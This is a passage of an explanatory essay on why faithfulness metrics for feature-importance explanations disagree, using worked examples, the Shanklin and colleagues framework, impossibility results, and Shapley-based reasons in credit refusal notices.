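The explanation exists for an additive model whose features all push the output up. For the worked model's log-odds, it is B, (1, 3, 0), because its importances add up to the exact fall in log-odds for every set of features. But A, (2, 1, 0), scores better on infidelity with small random noise. Guo and colleagues resolved this conflict by changing the infidelity metric. Their version removes whole features instead of adding noise, and uses a correlation instead of a squared error. B scores 1 on this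 version and A scores 0.71.

DeepFaith trains a network to approximate the ideal explanation instead of calculating it directly. The network first learns to imitate existing explanations that score well on all ten metrics, and is then trained to raise the correlation itself. Two of the 12 tests used tables, one of health-survey data on 2,278 people and one of spending by 440 wholesale customers. Among nine methods, DeepFaith's average rank across the ten metrics was 1.8 on both tables, and the closest competitors averaged 2.8 and 2.3. That is a good result, but an explanation that was best on every metric would average 1. LIME and Kernel SHAP were also weak competitors because they ran with only ten samples.

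The health-survey results also show how much scores depend on a metric's settings. In Guo and colleagues' formulas, faithfulness correlation uses every set of features and infidelity uses a random sample of sets, so their averages should be similar. DeepFaith scored 0.788 on one and 0.238 on the other. The two calculations probably differed in how they removed features or measured the change in output, and the theorem covers only metrics that share those settings.

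### One model, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues defend the other answer. They call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and row, the metrics rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. They use a single example to prove that every pair among infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness is rank-non-equivalent.

The model has four yes/no features. The row to explain is all 1s, and the baseline is all 0s. The model's output for the full row is 20 (dividing every output by 20 would turn them into probabilities). Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 on its own lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The output is 1 when only features 1 and 2 remain, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4.

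| Importance vector | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric has a different winner because the features interact. Feature 1 has a large effect when the other three are present, but features 1 and 2 on their own produce almost no output. Sampling noise can't be the cause, because the calculation has none. The mismatch between slopes and shares can't be the cause either, because every feature moves by exactly 1, which makes a slope and a share the same number.

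This definition of non-equivalence is easy to satisfy, however, because one reversal is enough. Two metrics that agree on 99.9% of explanations can still be non-equivalent, and so can a metric and a version of it with a programming error. The proof shows that the choice of metric can determine which explanation ranks higher, but it doesn't explain why metrics disagree.

### Three choices in every metric

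To explain the disagreements, Shanklin and colleagues write each metric in the same form:

faithfulness of e = A[ ℓ(ω) ], over comparisons ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, and the other three symbols stand for choices that the designer of a metric has to make:

- **Comparison (ν):** which altered rows to compare with the original row.
- **Assessment (ℓ):** which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
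- **Aggregation (A):** how to combine the assessments into one score.

They rewrite eight metrics this way and sort them into three groups. Each rewritten metric ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

| Group | Metric | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Random perturbations of the row | Small squared gap between the predicted and actual change | Mean |
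| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features at the baseline | Fall in output, paired with the set's total importance | Correlation |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | Large fall in output | One comparison |
| Dependence | AOPC | Top features replaced in turn | Large fall in output | Mean |
| Dependence | PGI | Noise added to the top features | Large change in either direction | Mean |
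| Retained support | Sufficiency | All other features removed | High remaining output | One comparison |
| Retained support | Insertion | Top features restored in turn | High output | Mean |
| Retained support | PGU | Noise added to all other features | Small change in either direction | Mean |

The table shows that comprehensiveness and AOPC have the same assessment and differ only in their comparisons. The two correspondence metrics use the importance values in their assessment, while the other six use the explanation only to determine which features to alter.

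AXE's score for a single row also seems to fit this form, although AXE is not among the eight. The score compares the row with its nearest real rows on the named features, treats the same predicted class as the favourable response, and takes the mean. That would put AXE in the retained-support group, with neighbours from the data instead of artificial rows.

Shanklin and colleagues borrow a distinction from the theory of measurement in social science. Two measures of "democracy" might disagree because their designers have rival ideas of what democracy is, because they made a shared idea precise in different ways, or because one measures the same thing less accurately. They argue that faithfulness metrics disagree mostly because they make a shared idea of faithfulness precise in different ways. All eight metrics check a claim about the model against the model's outputs, but the claims differ.

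They also argue, without relying on the table, that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and that nobody can check a statement's accuracy without knowing what it states. An importance vector doesn't specify what it states, so readers can take the same numbers as predictions, a ranking or a shortlist.

### Weak points in the argument

The shared standard partly reflects how Shanklin and colleagues chose the metrics. One condition limits each assessment to the model's outputs for the original and altered rows. This rules out scoring against a model's known coefficients, and they also exclude remove-and-retrain tests such as ROAR. A supporter of ROAR could say that a feature is important if a new model can't do without its information. That looks like a competing definition of importance, and the eight metrics can't show whether such definitions exist.

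Their case against measurement error is also too quick. They point out that each rewritten metric matches its original exactly, and conclude that the metrics must define different quantities. But every formula correctly computes the quantity it defines. A bathroom scale that reads 2 kg too high correctly measures "weight plus 2 kg", and it is still faulty. To show that a metric isn't faulty, someone has to give a reason for wanting the quantity it measures.

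The baseline, or reference value, is the most important example. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of baseline could count as part of the claim or as a source of error, depending on the setting and the method. This is a large concession because changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a feature's importance. If an applicant wants a comparison with the average borrower, the mean is part of the question. If a benchmark replaces a person's age with 0 because that is the software's default, it may compute the result perfectly and still produce nothing useful.

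One test is to hold the claim and the settings fixed and see whether the metrics still disagree. On the worked model, infidelity and faithfulness correlation stopped disagreeing once infidelity treated the importances as shares, so their disagreement came from testing different claims. For the diamond-price network, the six infidelity scores differed by no more, or only slightly more, than scores vary between runs, so more runs might make that ranking reliable, but changing the claim would not.

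### Results that no better metric can change

Some conflicts come from mathematical limits on explanations. For some explainers, including SHAP and integrated gradients, the values add up to the change in output, and the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for classes of models as flexible as neural networks, such explainers can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks, including describing how the model behaves near a row and finding features it shouldn't rely on.

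For example, if a model with one feature outputs 0 at the baseline and 1 at the row being explained, any explainer whose importances sum to the difference must give that feature an importance of 1. This holds whether the output is rising, flat or falling at that row. Someone who wants to know whether a slightly higher value would raise the output can't learn this from the importance, but can by running the model again with that value. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, because simply running the model repeatedly can then do better than a complex explainer.

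This theorem supports the point that two explainers could agree, both returning 1 here, and still be no help to the person asking about a small increase. Sarpong and Commey instead cite it as a reason why disagreement between explainers is unavoidable.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated and equally good models can rely on different ones. The proof was checked in the language Lean. In the worked table, one training run might produce −2 + 2·x1 + x2 and another −2 + x2 + 2·x3. A faithful ranking puts x1 above x3 for the first model and below it for the second. A ranking that stays the same when the model is retrained can't do both, unless it leaves x1 and x3 unordered, which makes it incomplete. A metric that rewards stability across training runs will therefore sometimes conflict with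 one that rewards faithfulness to a single model, even if both are measured without error.

### What a credit refusal has to explain

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on adverse action notices, the letters in which American lenders give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Congress introduced the requirement to give reasons in 1976, both to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors.

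A lender can't meet the requirement just by saying that the applicant missed the qualifying score or fell short of the lender's internal standards, as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant.

The interpretation gives two examples of how a lender can choose the reasons, but doesn't prescribe a method. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for people at or slightly above the passing score or for all applicants. In 2025 the bureau withdrew its guidance on applying these duties to complex algorithms, but according to Shanklin and colleagues, the duty to give accurate reasons is still in force.

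Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, set out the Wells Fargo procedure:

1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
2. Combine closely correlated columns into one factor, such as "delinquency".
3. Use the Shapley formula to divide the difference in log-odds of default among the factors, with the reference values standing in for absent factors. Each factor's share is its baseline Shapley value.
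4. Name the factors with the largest values.

They demonstrated the procedure on simulated data for 50,000 credit-card customers, with ten columns and a neural network that refused anyone whose predicted risk of default was above 25%. The reference profile used the 75th percentile of each column and had a risk of 1.6%. These are the values for two refused applicants:

| Factor | Applicant with a 29.4% risk | Applicant with an 85.8% risk |
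| --- | --- | --- |
| Age of credit history | 1.925 | 1.785 |
| Credit inquiries | 1.173 | 0 |
| Delinquency | 0 | 4.476 |
| Balances | 0.126 | −0.328 |
| Use of credit | 0.018 | −0.018 |

If each notice gives two reasons, the lower-risk applicant's notice lists credit history and inquiries, and the higher-risk applicant's lists delinquency and credit history.

Combining the columns changed the second letter. Before they were combined, the higher-risk applicant's two largest values were 1.850 for accounts at least 30 days late and 1.712 for the amount past due. Both measure delinquency, so a two-reason notice would have repeated one problem and left out credit history, which had 1.565. Adding the separate values afterwards gives a slightly different total from combining the columns first. The three delinquency columns add up to 4.546 separately and 4.476 as a single factor.

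Combining columns also makes the explanation less specific. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a high value for a group of columns on revolving credit doesn't show whether the problem was high use of credit, a high balance or a low limit. The lender still has to decide which to name.

### The metric behind the procedure

Shanklin and colleagues work out which form of faithfulness correlation would always give the highest score to the notices that this procedure chooses. The metric returns random groups of factors to their reference values, sampling the groups according to Kernel SHAP's weights. It then correlates the fall in log-odds with the share of the notice's reasons that were in the group. Among notices of the same length, the one with the highest average Shapley value always scores highest.

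In Shanklin and colleagues' loan example, the notice that names delinquency and inquiries scores 0.69 on this metric, and the one that names delinquency and high use of credit scores 0.60. Comprehensiveness ranks them in the opposite order. Shanklin and colleagues derived the metric from the procedure, so the procedure's success on it is no evidence that the procedure is faithful. The metric is useful because it shows what someone defending the procedure would have to justify.

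They first consider the reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so they favour a reference close to the approval standard. The first official example and the aim of showing applicants where they fell short both support this. But the other official example uses the average of all applicants, so the rules permit a reference near the cut-off without requiring one.

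The lower-risk applicant shows why the reference matters. A 25% risk corresponds to log-odds of −1.10, and this applicant's log-odds were −0.88, so the application missed the cut-off by 0.22. The procedure explained the much larger gap of 3.24 between the applicant and a very safe reference profile. About 93% of that gap lies between the reference profile and the cut-off, and that part has little to do with why this application failed.

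The applicant had made three credit inquiries in the past year, which added about 1.01 to the log-odds. The model was close to linear in that column, so one fewer inquiry would probably have been enough for approval. A reference just inside the cut-off could therefore have ranked inquiries first, but the safe profile ranked the age of the credit history first, which an applicant can improve only by waiting.

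Nair and colleagues mention that the reference could be the nearest point on the decision boundary, or the nearest point the applicant could reach by changing only some features. They warn that the boundary is an estimate, and that a different reference for each applicant may be hard to explain to customers.

The treatment of interactions is harder to settle. Splitting a joint effect between factors avoids counting it twice, which makes sense if "principal reasons" means the factors responsible for the largest shares of the gap. The rules don't specify that meaning, and the loan example showed that ranking factors by their shares can hide an error worth correcting, although ranking them by their individual effects also has problems. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting justifies a reference tied to the approval standard, but that using Shapley values to rank reasons needs further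 argument.

They examine only the comparison and leave the assessment and aggregation for future work. So even in a setting with a written law, an official interpretation and a stated purpose, they could justify only part of one of the three choices. This supports their view that a metric needs a justification, but it also suggests a setting will rarely narrow the choice to one metric.

### When disagreement is informative

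In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a reporting checklist for studies that use feature importances. Its ten items are:

1. the model and the output being explained
2. what counts as a feature, and any grouping or rescaling
3. the baseline
4. what it means for a feature to be absent
5. the path or sampling method
6. the axioms that the explainer satisfies
7. approximation error and random seeds
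8. a check that the explanation changes when the model's weights or training labels are randomised
9. at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric
10. known weaknesses that apply

The checklist rests on the principle that a conflict between two explainers is informative about the model only to the extent that both use the same definition of absence, baseline, path and perturbations. Otherwise, the conflict reflects those choices. Before reporting a conflict, researchers should check that both explainers used the same output and features, compare their baselines and definitions of absence, and measure each one's approximation error against a longer run.

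A disagreement caused by a difference between explanation methods can still reveal something about the model. Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values follow different paths from the baseline to the row, but they always agree on an additive model if they share a baseline. If exact calculations from the same baseline disagree, the model must contain an interaction.

A reversal between comprehensiveness and sufficiency on the log-odds is likewise worth investigating because it reveals an interaction, even though the two metrics test different claims.

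The checklist covers metric settings less thoroughly than explainer settings, as one of its own examples shows. The example describes SHAP values for a credit-risk model with 14 columns and reports an infidelity of 0.012 with Gaussian noise of 0.1. That form of infidelity treats importances as slopes, but SHAP values are contributions. The example gives no score for a random or all-zero explanation, so a reader can't tell whether 0.012 is good. It also omits the stability metric that the checklist's ninth item requires.

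### What to decide before scoring

An evaluator can avoid much of this confusion by deciding six things before running any metric. The last column of this table gives one reasonable set of choices for a lender checking its refusal notices.

| Setting | What to decide and report | Example for refusal notices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | What the explanation says about the model, and on which output | Moving the named factors to the reference values would lower the log-odds of default |
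| Baseline | The replacement values and the reason for them | The profile of applicants just above the passing score |
| Perturbation | Which features change together, and by how much | All the named factors, moved fully to the reference values |
| k | How many features the explanation names | The number of reasons in the letter, up to four |
| Encoding | Which columns count as one feature | Related columns form one factor, with a rule for naming the specific problem |
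| Aggregation | How to combine results across comparisons, rows and metrics | The average fall, and the share of letters with a fall near zero |

If a lender tries several baselines and values of k before choosing, it can pick the combination that makes its preferred explainer look best. Writing the choices down first prevents this, and running the alternatives afterwards shows whether the result depends on those choices.

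The claim also determines whether to score slopes or contributions. If an explainer returns the other kind, the evaluator has to convert its values or leave that explainer out of the comparison.

Combining metrics into one score can reintroduce a disagreement that the other settings have resolved. Guo and colleagues summarised ten metrics by their average rank, and six of the ten removed or restored features in order of importance. The average therefore gives most of its weight to feature rankings, although nobody decided that these matter most. Reporting a separate score for each claim would let readers apply their own priorities.

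Averaging over people can hide problems too. Subhash and colleagues use the term homogeneity for whether explanations are equally good for different groups. A lender whose notices are accurate for 95% of applicants may have a serious problem if most of the other 5% belong to one group, and will find out only if it reports scores for each group separately.
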